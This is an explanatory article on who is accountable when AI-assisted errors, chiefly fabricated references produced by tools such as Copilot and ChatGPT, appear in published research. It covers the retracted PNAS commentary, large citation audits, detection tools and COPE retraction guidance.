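# Who Answers When an AI-Assisted Error Is Published in Research

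## The people and companies behind a published claim, and one retracted paper

Accountability for AI-assisted errors in research concerns who must explain, correct and accept the consequences of a false statement published with the help of an AI tool. Researchers now use such tools to search the literature, polish prose, write code, draw figures and format references, and some of the tools' errors end up in published papers. Journals and publishers apply codes of publication ethics to these errors, universities and funding agencies apply rules on research misconduct, and courts decide whether one party owes another compensation. Most of these rules are older than generative AI (software that produces new text or images on request) and were developed for claims that people had written themselves.

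The easiest error of this kind to prove is the fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 such references in 2,810 of them (*Fabricated citations*, 2026). The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Not all of these references come from AI, because paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers) and deliberate cheats also invent them, as Topaz and colleagues acknowledge.

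On 29 September 2025, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published "Curiouser and curiouser: Meningeal lymphoid structures in the aging brain", a commentary by two researchers at Ariel University and Tel Aviv University in Israel. The journal retracted it on 6 July 2026. 李 and 梅 (2026) summarised the journal's explanation in *谁的锅？* ("Who takes the blame?"). PNAS editors had noticed citations that they could not verify. The authors acknowledged that they had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn PubMed IDs into formatted references and had not checked the result before submitting. Most of the dozen or more references matched nothing in public databases.

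A PubMed ID is a serial number that the US National Library of Medicine gives to each record in PubMed, its index of the biomedical literature. Reference-management programs have for years turned these numbers into references by looking up the authors, title, journal and year. So if the numbers on the authors' list were right, they had real papers, and the false statements were introduced in the last clerical step, when the numbers were turned into references.

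The commentary also broke a rule on images. The authors had made its first figure with generative AI, which PNAS prohibits for images and graphics unless the software is itself the object of study. But PNAS is among the many publishers that let authors use AI tools on text if they disclose it, according to a guide from the MIT Communication Lab (2023, updated November 2026). PNAS required authors to verify whatever the tool produced and take full responsibility for it. Sixteen months before the commentary appeared, the journal had also published an editorial by Blau, Cerf and Enriquez (2024), *Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI*, about keeping people accountable when they use AI in research.

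Topaz and colleagues write that each reference "implicitly asserts that a verifiable source exists" and that the source supports the point at hand. The commentary discussed other people's findings and reported no experiments of its own, but on that view it still made a false factual claim with every reference that led to no source, whatever the merits of its argument about the brain.

### Why a language model produces a paper that does not exist

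A language model, such as the one in Copilot, is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next fragment. To write, it computes how probable each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this process checks the output against the facts. When a fact appears often in the training text, the most probable continuation is usually true, which is why the method works as well as it does.

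Language models are especially prone to inventing references. References have a rigid form (surnames, year, title, journal, volume, pages), and a model trained on millions of them can reproduce that form almost perfectly, filling each slot with something likely for the topic. PubMed IDs are even harder to get right, because apart from a rough date, the number carries no information about the paper. Unless the model has learned which number belongs to which paper, it can only guess. Developers' later training can make the problem worse when their tests give credit for a right answer and none for admitting ignorance, because a model then scores better by guessing.

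Wikipedia's editors have met the same failure in reverse. In *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, an opinion piece for the editors' newspaper *The Signpost*, Polygnotus (2026) described articles in which ChatGPT had supplied PubMed IDs that lead to real but irrelevant papers. An article about a fish, for example, cited a 1975 study of lorazepam, a sedative, and sexual disorders. In the PNAS case, the numbers were the input and the output was invented papers.

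Fabricated references are hard to spot by eye. Those in the biomedical audit were specific to their topics and correctly formatted, with real researchers' names and plausible dates, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

A tool can avoid most of this by copying the reference from a database instead of having the model generate it. Many assistants now search before they answer, and in late November 2026 Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". That may turn out to be right for references, though published work lags behind the tools because biomedical papers take roughly 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. A model can still misreport what a real paper found, and that error is harder to catch because the cited paper exists.

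### Who could have seen it, and who could have changed it

The model developer is the company that trains the underlying AI model. It decides how much to penalise confident guessing in training, and it can measure and publish how often its model gets references wrong. It had no way of seeing this manuscript. The tool vendor is the company that offers the product the researcher uses, here Microsoft, and it may build on another company's model. Copilot has run mostly on models from OpenAI, though 李 and 梅 do not identify the one involved. Unlike the developer, the vendor could connect the assistant to PubMed or have it flag any reference it had not looked up. Microsoft may also have held a record of the exchange, but it had no reason to read it and could not have known the text was going to a journal.

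The authors had the numbers, the output and, presumably, the papers. Checking a dozen references takes a few minutes, and either author could have done it. In bigger teams, one person often assembles the reference list and the rest never open it. This is one reason some journals ask for a guarantor, a named author who takes responsibility for the integrity of the whole paper.

Checking does not always catch false references, though. Maxim Topaz, who led the biomedical audit and researches medical AI at Columbia University, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI breeding a crisis in biomedical research?"), that he came to the subject after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew that such tools make things up, so he checked all the references himself over several rounds of revision. The journal's editor then queried one of them, and it turned out that the chatbot had inserted a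 paper that did not exist. Any conscientious author could miss a false reference in the same way. A fair judgement of fault has to distinguish Topaz, who missed one despite checking, from the PNAS authors, who did not check and most of whose references were false.

Reviewers could look up every entry in a manuscript's reference list, but few do, since journals ask them to judge the argument, usually without pay. A specialist might still notice an unfamiliar title in a small field. Journals often send commentaries to few outside reviewers or none, and 李 and 梅 do not say whether anyone outside PNAS reviewed this one. Sometimes the review is a sham. In May 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high-school student who had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and had not verified them, Retraction Watch reported. The journal also cited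 evidence of manipulated peer review but would not give details.

The editor chooses the reviewers and decides what to accept, so an editor can stop a paper by asking one question, as Topaz's editor did. At PNAS, the question came after publication. An editor can also look out for researchers whom everyone else involved has overlooked, those credited with papers they never wrote. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed the scholar Sarah S. Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work, a courtesy that surprised her.

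Publishers own the submission and production systems, so they are well placed to check every reference automatically. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals said that they already ran such a check and had found no fabricated references in their published papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also reported having tools, and PLOS was still looking into it. Publishers also control corrections to the published record, but at the time of the biomedical audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had received no publisher action, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. Publishers had acted on about 45 of the 2,810 papers.

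Universities and funders are the furthest removed from a paper's text and rarely see it before publication, but they train researchers, set conditions on jobs and grants, and can discipline people. The University of Hong Kong had to do so after a journal in the Springer Nature group retracted a paper on the city's falling fertility. The retraction came in December 2025, two months after publication, because AI had invented some of the paper's references. The corresponding author, a professor, asked for the retraction and gave up an associate deanship and his research-administration posts. The university said it would deal with the first author, a doctoral student, under its disciplinary procedures. 李 and 梅 mention no such step by the two Israeli universities, and no funder.

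### Cause, accountability and liability

Most people would blame Copilot or the authors for the PNAS references. Both answers can be right because they address different questions.

An error like this one has several causes, each of which made a difference, and finding one does not rule out the others. Without Copilot, or with a version that searched PubMed, the false references would probably never have existed. If the authors had checked the references, or PNAS had screened them before printing, the false ones would still have existed but would not have been published.

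Accountability is the duty to explain a claim when questioned, correct it if it is wrong, and accept the consequences. An AI system can cause an error, but it cannot carry that duty because it has no job to lose and does not respond to the journal when a reader complains. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, physicians who wrote the commentary that accompanied the audit, want authors to answer for the whole manuscript, including the references. On that principle, an author can be accountable for an error in a reference list that a colleague prepared. Microsoft's product helped to cause the error, but the company owed PNAS no explanation because it had not signed or submitted anything.

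Liability is a legal duty, enforceable in court, to compensate someone for harm. It requires a person who suffered the harm and a rule that shifts the cost onto somebody else. An author can be fully accountable for an error without owing anyone compensation. Conversely, an employer may have to pay for a mistake that an employee made at work, even if no manager knew of it. When a company's terms of use say that users must check the output, the company is trying to settle liability between itself and the user. Those terms do not change what a journal expects of its authors.

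### The three sets of rules

Journals and publishers enforce publication ethics. Many follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers, or from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. They mainly consider whether readers can rely on the paper, but also whether the authors followed the journal's policies. An editor can retract a paper without deciding whether anyone meant to deceive. In the PNAS case, the editors had enough grounds to retract once they knew that most of the references did not exist and that the authors had not checked them. Journals can publish corrections, expressions of concern (public warnings while an inquiry runs) and retractions. They can also refuse to consider an author's later work and write to the author's employer, but they cannot fire anyone or award money.

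Research misconduct rules apply to researchers rather than papers. In the United States, universities do most of the investigating, and the federal Office of Research Integrity oversees them when the Public Health Service funds the work. Federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism done intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, where recklessness is indifference to a known risk of any of the three. The definition excludes honest error. Universities can discipline or dismiss researchers, and the government can bar them from federal funding for years. Bauchner would count fabricated references as misconduct, but under the federal test, much depends on what the authors understood about the tool. The US rules would apply to the two Israeli authors only if American money had supported the work. Other countries have their own systems. In Sweden, a national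 committee dismissed a case against a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University over allegations that her recent book contained hallucinated references, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). She had disputed the allegation about her references.

Courts decide civil liability, and only after somebody sues. In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or group), fell short of it, and so caused a loss that the law recognises. Some claims over defective products rest on strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. A court can award damages and sometimes order a party to do or stop doing something. The PNAS commentary would be a weak basis for a lawsuit, since a scientist who searched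 for the nonexistent papers might lose only an afternoon. If the invented references had supported a drug dose and a doctor had relied on it, an injured patient's lawyer could consider claims against the authors, the journal and both AI companies.

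## Finding the error and where it entered

Under all three sets of rules, someone first has to establish what is wrong with the paper and how the error got there. The PNAS authors made that easy by admitting how they had used Copilot. More often, an investigator starts from one suspicious line that could have got there in several ways.

In early 2026, Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who detects fabricated papers, learned that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) did not lead to his work. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill (*The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, 2026) that ChatGPT had suggested possible references, that the authors had reviewed and verified them, and that one corrupted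 entry had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the reference. This error entered during the literature search, whereas the one at PNAS entered while the authors were formatting references.

The five main kinds of AI-assisted error are fabricated references, real references that do not support the claim, data or images that a tool has generated or altered, faulty analysis code, and copied text.

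### References that do not exist

A fabricated reference can enter when an author asks a chatbot for literature, or when a tool drafts, translates or formats the text. Even a tool that can search the web makes mistakes at the formatting step. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a test in which three models wrote entries in BibTeX, a common file format for references. The models searched the web for 97.4% of the entries, and in those entries they got 84.2% of the fields (author, title, year and so on) right. For recent papers, the figure was 65%.

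An author can also copy a fabricated reference from someone else's paper without using an AI tool. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that lead to no publication and exist only because other papers cite them.

Checking one reference by hand takes little work. *Nature*'s news team followed the link or DOI, then searched the web, then looked in the archives of the named journal. It did this for the 100 publications that a screening program had rated most suspicious out of more than 4,000 from 2025. Of these, 65 had at least one reference that matched no publication the team could find. Another 22 had genuine references, and 13 stayed unclear, some because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

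The work of checking references grows quickly with their number. For *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 16 people took about a month to check 2,530 references that the study's software had flagged in computer science papers. They confirmed 739 as invalid, so about seven flags in ten were false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, confirmed a smaller share, 30 of 464 candidates, under deliberately strict criteria. Authors are in the best position to check because they have only their own list to deal with, but 41.5% of the authors Xu and colleagues surveyed admitted pasting in BibTeX entries unchecked, and 76.7% of the reviewers did not inspect references thoroughly.

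Software can do the first pass, but it flags too many genuine references for its results to be conclusive. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free checkers on 104 references, 33 of which they knew to be faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 faulty ones. Most of these tools read references from a PDF and look them up in databases, so a badly extracted title or an unindexed journal can make a genuine reference look invented.

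In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to nothing. In November, after a reader's question, he corrected the figure to 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references (İlter, 2026, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*). His first program had read past the end of DOIs, which made valid ones fail, and had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 references it had labelled phantoms was among the 13.

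Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine pieces of real publications. Two of them carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so following the link alone would not have exposed them. An investigator therefore has to compare title, authors, journal and identifier together, and to distinguish "not found" from "could not check".

### Two audits of the published record

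The audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* covered 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers. The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed ID. The team's software compared each reference that had an ID with the PubMed record for that ID. After filtering out harmless mismatches, it searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Google Scholar and two large indexes, Crossref and OpenAlex. The team classed a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of the four, and as a reference error if the work existed but the ID belonged to a different work.

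Retraction Watch printed the number of fabricated references as 4,406 instead of 4,046, apparently by swapping two digits. Columbia Nursing, the lead author's school, and Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) both give 4,046. The rate of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

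According to CIDRAP, the system's precision was 91%, meaning that about 91 of every 100 references it flagged as fabricated really were. At that rate, about 3,680 of the 4,046 flagged references were fabricated and 360 were false flags. The team validated the system on 500 records. If all of those were flagged references, sampling error alone could put the number of false flags anywhere from about 275 to 480.

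About 9% of flags, or one in eleven, are wrong, and this is the rate that matters to an author whose reference has been flagged. The system checked 97 million references, so the 360 false flags amount to only about one in 270,000 references checked. But most affected papers had only one or two flagged references, so a single mistake can put a sound paper on the list. In the worst case, where each false flag is the only flag in its paper, about one in eight of the 2,810 papers would be listed wrongly.

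False flags do not explain the increase, however. If they are spread evenly, they come to about 1.5 per 10,000 papers. That would be a large part of the 2023 rate of about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, but very little of the early 2026 rate of 56.9. Removing them would make the increase proportionally larger.

The team estimated the system's precision but not its recall (the share of all fabricated references that it caught), so the number of fabrications it missed is unknown. The team also left out the 23% of references without a PubMed ID, which probably include many of the fabrications. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) found that 54% of the fabricated references from three chatbots had no identifier, compared with 26% of the others. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces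 systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

Zhao and colleagues covered more fields, checking 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science and law) and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. They looked up every title in two large indexes and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search, so they measured the failure rate before language models were widely used and counted only the excess above it. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

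Topaz and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both studied PubMed Central, but the Zhao team's estimate of fabricated references is about twenty times higher. For the end of 2025, the Topaz team's figures work out at about 0.013% of the references they checked. Part of the difference must come from references without a PubMed ID, which only the Zhao team counted. Some may also come from real papers whose titles an AI tool had reworded in the citation, so that a title search would miss them. The lower figure is the safer estimate of how many fabrications someone could prove, but the higher one is probably closer to the extent of the damage.

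Zhao and colleagues' method cannot identify which unmatched reference is fabricated, so it doesn't help in a single case, but it does show how rarely existing checks remove these errors. The team estimated that 78.8% of nonexistent references got past arXiv's moderators. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

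### Real papers that do not support the claim

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the *Lancet* audit "simplistic" and described fabricated references as the "tip of the iceberg". He thinks the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that refer to real work but are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Zhao and colleagues also consider misused real citations more common and harder to detect than fabricated ones.

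*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts citation errors into nine categories. Some, such as a changed number or a reversed result, can be found by comparing the sentence with its source side by side. Finding others requires understanding both texts, as when a finding about Twitter becomes a claim about all social media, or when the source supports only half of the sentence. These errors enter when a tool drafts a sentence and attaches a paper to it, or when an author cites a paper from an AI summary without opening the paper.

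Somebody has to read the cited paper to catch an error in how it is reported. That can take a few minutes for a percentage and much longer for a claim that depends on the methods, and the papers in the *Lancet* audit had about 50 references each. A co-author who knows the literature can check them with the least effort. Liu and colleagues tested eight language models as checkers, and all of them had the most trouble with errors that require understanding to detect.

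Hosseini is clearly right that misrepresented references are more common than nonexistent ones. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of hand checks in medical journals, which found that 25.4% of references misrepresented their source and 11.9% were seriously wrong. Even on SSRN, the excess of nonexistent references was below 2%. But the 2015 review predates generative AI, so people made those errors without its help. Misreading a real paper is common, while a careful human author has little reason to cite one that does not exist. A misused reference is therefore very little evidence of whether AI was involved.

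### Chatbots and tools that search

Which of these two errors is more likely depends on the tool. When a chatbot works only from its training, it often invents references. Xu and colleagues had 13 models produce citations across 40 areas of computer science, and the share that did not exist ranged from 14% to 95%. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked three chatbots, with web search off, for 300 references in neurocritical care and told them not to make any up. The share that did not exist was 28.3% overall, 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

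Tools that look up papers give far fewer references that can't be found. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), thirteen Massachusetts librarians tested six tools in August and September 2024. They could not find 70% of the articles ChatGPT gave, compared with 3% for Perplexity, which searches the web, and 0% for OpenEvidence, which is built for medical literature. In a later cardiology test, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, no tool invented references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, 17% of ChatGPT-5's references did not exist, and all of those came after the eleventh.

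AI models that can search still invent some of the web addresses they cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) compares models that search with "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. The agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the search models, although one of the two agents invented only 3.5%.

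A reference can also exist and still be wrong. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave AI agents ten biomedical databases to search and checked the 4,863 citations they produced. Only 0.7% did not lead to a paper. Of the rest, an AI model acting as judge rated 15.9% as leading to a paper that did not support the claim, and a model from a different family rated 10.6% that way. In one case, an agent reported the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine roughly correctly and named the right trial, but gave the PubMed ID of an eye study. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports a similar pattern in orthopaedics. Of 2,736 references, 7% did not exist, but 37% had a wrong PubMed ID and only 49% were correct in every detail.

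Developers have since replaced many of these models, but an investigator needs to know which tool the author used, perhaps a year before the paper appeared, and whether its search function was on. This helps narrow down what probably happened. A list full of nonexistent papers suggests a chatbot without search, while a list of real but irrelevant papers fits a tool that searched and then linked claims to the wrong papers.

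### Data, images, code and text

Errors in data and images usually enter during analysis or when someone prepares a figure. An author might ask a chatbot to tidy a spreadsheet and get back a table with a few missing values filled in, or use an AI image editor to sharpen a microscope picture and get cells that were not on the slide. Readers would not notice either change, and reviewers usually see only the finished figure. Whoever holds the original files is best placed to catch the change by comparing the two versions. This takes minutes if the originals are in order, but may be impossible if they are gone.

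Faulty code can also introduce errors at the analysis stage, and it is most dangerous when it runs without an error message. A script written by an AI assistant might treat the code for "no answer", often -99, as a measurement, or drop every patient who appears in only one of two tables. A colleague can find such faults by running the script on invented data for which the right answer is known, or by writing the analysis again independently, which can take from an hour to several weeks. Reviewers seldom run an author's code. If the team used version control (software that stores every change to a file with its date and the account that made it), an investigator can find the exact change that introduced the fault. The history shows who saved the change, but another person or an AI assistant may have written it.

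Copied text is the easiest of the five errors to find. It enters during drafting, when a model reproduces a passage from its training text or stays too close to a paper that the author pasted in. Journals run similarity software such as iThenticate, which compares a manuscript with published work and highlights the overlap in minutes. It is less reliable on text that a tool has paraphrased or translated. The overlap is enough to prove copying, but it does not show whether the author or the tool did it.

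### Errors added after submission

Some errors enter a paper after the manuscript is submitted. Publishers and archives match references to databases to add links and identifiers, and a program that accepts approximate matches can attach a real paper's identifier to the wrong reference. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggested that many of the fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit got their PubMed IDs this way, since few journals ask authors for those IDs. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how thousands of nonexistent papers came to have PubMed IDs.

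İlter found similar faults in the records themselves. Two references in his sample carried identifiers that the Association for Computing Machinery, a publisher, displays as DOIs but has never registered, so they don't work. Another reference credited a *Nature* article to "Jo, A.", probably a fragment of the name of its illustrator, Pawel Jońca, picked up from automatically collected data.

References can also be wrongly added to or lost from the metadata (the machine-readable description of a paper) that publishers send to databases. In a case study that Liu and colleagues describe, at least 9% of references had been sneaked into the metadata to inflate citation counts, though they weren't in the papers, while 56% of the genuine ones were missing. An investigator who works only from a database can therefore blame authors for references they never wrote. The publisher can settle this in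 minutes by opening the file the authors submitted.

### Working backwards through the files

An investigator can find where an error entered by looking for the earliest file that contains it, working backward from the published page to the proofs, the accepted and submitted manuscripts, the authors' drafts and reference library, and finally the exchange with the AI tool. If a reference is correct in the submitted file and wrong in the proofs, the error entered during production. If a reference manager holds the correct entry and the next draft has a false one, the error entered between the two.

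Misconduct inquiries into research funded by the US Public Health Service have formal rules for collecting this material. Under the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025), the institution must secure the evidence promptly and, whenever possible, before or when it notifies the accused researcher. The guidance calls for original data files with their metadata rather than screenshots, and enough records for a reviewer to trace a published figure to its source. The institution must document who holds the evidence and keep it for seven years after the case ends. The guidance gives hard drives, notebooks and instrument files as examples, not chat logs, but it covers whatever the researcher used to generate data, document results and draw conclusions, which would include a chatbot.

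A chat log is the best evidence of what the author asked for and what the tool produced, but users can delete conversations, vendors may keep them for only a limited time, and a log may give the product's name without the exact model version. If the log is gone, running the same prompt again proves little. In the librarians' test, different people who gave the same tool the same prompt mostly got different citations. A rerun that fails to reproduce a false reference therefore does not rule out the tool as its source, and one that succeeds does not show that the author got it that way.

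Authors benefit from keeping records. Chris Graf, director of research integrity at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had documented where an error arose, for example in a translation tool, and shown that the rest of the paper was reliable. In such cases the publisher corrects the paper. An exported copy of the conversation, the model's name and version, the date, and the file before and after the tool changed it would usually be enough to show where the error arose.

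### Detector scores

Some people instead use an AI detector, a program that estimates from patterns in the wording how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. Badalova and Mayr consider detectors such as Pangram unsuitable for judging references, because they do not check whether a reference exists or whether its details are right. Detectors also do not check whether a percentage is correct or whether code has a bug.

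A high score from an AI detector would do little to show where an error entered, even if detectors never made mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that 87.2% of the researchers they surveyed used AI tools in their work, and many journals allow this with disclosure. A score cannot show which tool produced a sentence, at which step, or whether the author checked it. Zhao and colleagues found that fields with more signs of AI writing had more nonexistent references, with a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields. But that accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields, and it cannot show what happened in one paper.

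A low score does not clear anyone either. The PNAS authors could have written every sentence of their commentary themselves and still published the references Copilot gave them.

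## Deciding whether to correct or retract

An editor can warn readers about an error without knowing how it got into the paper or whose fault it was. A doctor who relies on a nonexistent study is equally misinformed whether the author lied or forgot to check. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) therefore state that retraction is meant to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors", and list honest error and naive mistakes alongside misconduct as causes of unreliable papers.

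In The Scholarly Kitchen's interview *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, said that editors judge whether a paper is credible and institutions judge the authors' intentions and culpability. *Let's Return to Retractions Being Corrective, Not Punitive* (2024), by Kersjes, a COPE trustee who handles integrity cases at Springer Nature, makes the same distinction. Under COPE's guidelines, an editor who has credible grounds to suspect misconduct should tell the authors' institution early, but should not wait for its findings before retracting a paper that is clearly unreliable.

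Editors who consult only the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) could conclude that they should wait for an institution to investigate. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* tells them to find out the result of any institutional investigation and to retract if it proves misconduct, though it also refers them to COPE for further guidance. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, whose work has led to many retractions, wants COPE to state more plainly that most decisions need not wait for an institution.

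Retraction still hurts authors, whatever its purpose, as it did the professor in Hong Kong. Some of COPE's grounds for retraction, such as plagiarism, concern what authors did, so editors sometimes have to judge conduct.

### When to correct, warn or retract

COPE published its current retraction guidelines on 4 September 2025, along with separate guidance on expressions of concern. The guidelines are the third version since 2009. Kristin Inman, an ethics manager at the American Physiological Society, condensed both documents into an unofficial workflow in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. The table summarizes her criteria, with an invented example for each.

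| Action | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small error that leaves the conclusions intact and does not involve misconduct | A clinical trial with one nonexistent reference behind a background remark |
| Expression of concern | Serious, credible doubts, but inconclusive evidence or an unfinished inquiry | Several references that nobody can find, and authors who have not yet replied |
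| Retraction | Clear evidence of unreliable or misrepresented findings, or of misconduct | A review whose main conclusion rests on studies that do not exist |

Two of COPE's grounds for retraction matter particularly for AI-assisted errors. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE recommends retraction for "any form of misrepresentation", including undisclosed involvement of AI, and for "serious concerns about accountability for the research". COPE was thinking mainly of paper mills, but the same concern about accountability arises when no author can explain where a reference came from.

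Taken literally, the retraction ground about undisclosed AI covers many papers. Most of the researchers Xu and colleagues surveyed use AI tools, and some presumably forget to disclose it. Retracting a sound paper because its author used a chatbot to polish the abstract would not help readers. A more sensible reading is that the ground applies only when the undisclosed use misled readers about something important, such as who did the analysis. COPE has not settled the point. Ridgway told The Scholarly Kitchen that COPE deliberately left AI out of the Code of Conduct it published in summer 2026 because the tools change too quickly and journals differ in how much use they allow.

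COPE advises publishing an expression of concern if an inquiry into a credible concern will last "some time (eg several months)". The editor may later correct or retract the paper, decide that it needs no change, or leave the notice in place permanently because nobody can resolve the doubt.

Anyone can raise a concern, including readers, universities and authors. Elsevier asks authors who want to retract their own paper to notify their co-authors and explain the problem to the editor. The editor then decides, though COPE makes an exception for editors who are compromised or have a conflict of interest. The publisher can investigate, recommend an outcome and co-sign the notice, but COPE wants business interests kept out of the decision.

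### What the notice should contain

A retraction notice should give the paper's title and authors, link to the paper and be free to read, according to a summary of COPE's advice by CONCYTEC, Peru's national research council. COPE also allows editors to credit the person who raised the problem, with that person's permission, and asks them to mention any institutional investigation that prompted the retraction. The ICMJE adds that the notice should explain why the paper was retracted, and that the paper should stay online with a clear label on the abstract, full text and PDF. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complained to Retraction Watch that some journals' notices contain little more than the fact of retraction.

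Editors have to be careful about naming AI as the cause, because they can show that a reference does not exist but usually cannot show who or what made it up. PNAS could name Copilot because the authors had acknowledged using it. Without an admission or a chat log, editors can list the false references, report what the authors said about them, and state whether the authors had disclosed any use of AI. The list also helps researchers who have copied one of the false references into their own papers.

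### One false reference, or eighteen

Bauchner and Rivara argued in their commentary on the *Lancet* audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in a paper and retractions might make other authors check their references more closely. Deterrence fits poorly with COPE's purpose, since it means retracting one paper to change how other people behave. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report of the audit gave a better reason for the same rule. A reference to a paper that does not exist shows that the authors did not read what they cited, and readers may wonder what else they skipped.

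David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, disagrees with Bauchner and Rivara and thinks the decision "depends on the role the citation plays in supporting the results of the study". Topaz would likewise retract a paper when the false references are central to its conclusions, but thinks a correction may be more proportionate when there are only one or two and they are incidental. Of the papers he found with false references, 91% had only one or two.

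Suppose the report of a blood-pressure drug trial begins by saying that high blood pressure is common, and cites a survey that does not exist. Bauchner and Rivara would have the journal retract the report. Researchers who pool trial results would then lose good data that patients had volunteered to provide, because of a false reference for a claim nobody doubts. Resnik and Topaz would have the journal remove the reference and tell readers, which seems clearly better. One false reference is also weak evidence of general carelessness, since Topaz himself missed one after several rounds of checking. Retracting every paper on the audit's list would be riskier still, because up to about one in eight may have no fabricated reference.

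However, an article with one false reference may contain others. *Editors' Introduction* (Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch, 2026) describes such a case at *Disability Studies Quarterly*. After a reader reported that an article had credited them with a work they never wrote, the editors checked all 117 footnotes and found five more false citations.

At the other extreme, one paper in the audit had 18 fabricated references out of 30. Other papers had already cited some of the fabricated ones, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*. Bauchner and Rivara's rule would clearly cover this paper, and Topaz gave it as an example of one that deserves retraction.

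But a paper with just as many false references could avoid retraction under Resnik's approach if it reported its own data. A similar case arose at *Biology of Sport*, a Polish journal, when a commenter on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, found that a study of soccer players' ages cited 16 works that do not exist. The journal's editor-in-chief, Piotr Zmijewski, co-wrote the study. He denied using AI, and the journal will correct the paper rather than retract it, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. A defender of that decision could argue that the data on players' ages do not depend on the reference list.

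But the number of false references matters in its own right. An author who checked carefully might miss one but would be unlikely to miss sixteen. Readers usually have to take the authors' word that they collected and analysed the data properly, and that many false references give them good reason to doubt it. The publisher Taylor & Francis usually rejects a submission if the problem references are more than a small proportion of the list or substantially affect the integrity of the whole. Editors could sensibly apply the same rule to published papers.

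A single false reference can be enough to justify retracting a review article. Mohammad Hosseini, who wrote a paper with Resnik on hallucinated citations, points out that some references effectively function as data. If a review pools ten trials and one of them does not exist, the pooled result is wrong. The audit found a fabrication rate 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. COPE treats a systematic review as a candidate for retraction if its conclusions rely on corrected or retracted work, and relying on a study that never took place is surely no better.

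### The "impact on conclusions" test

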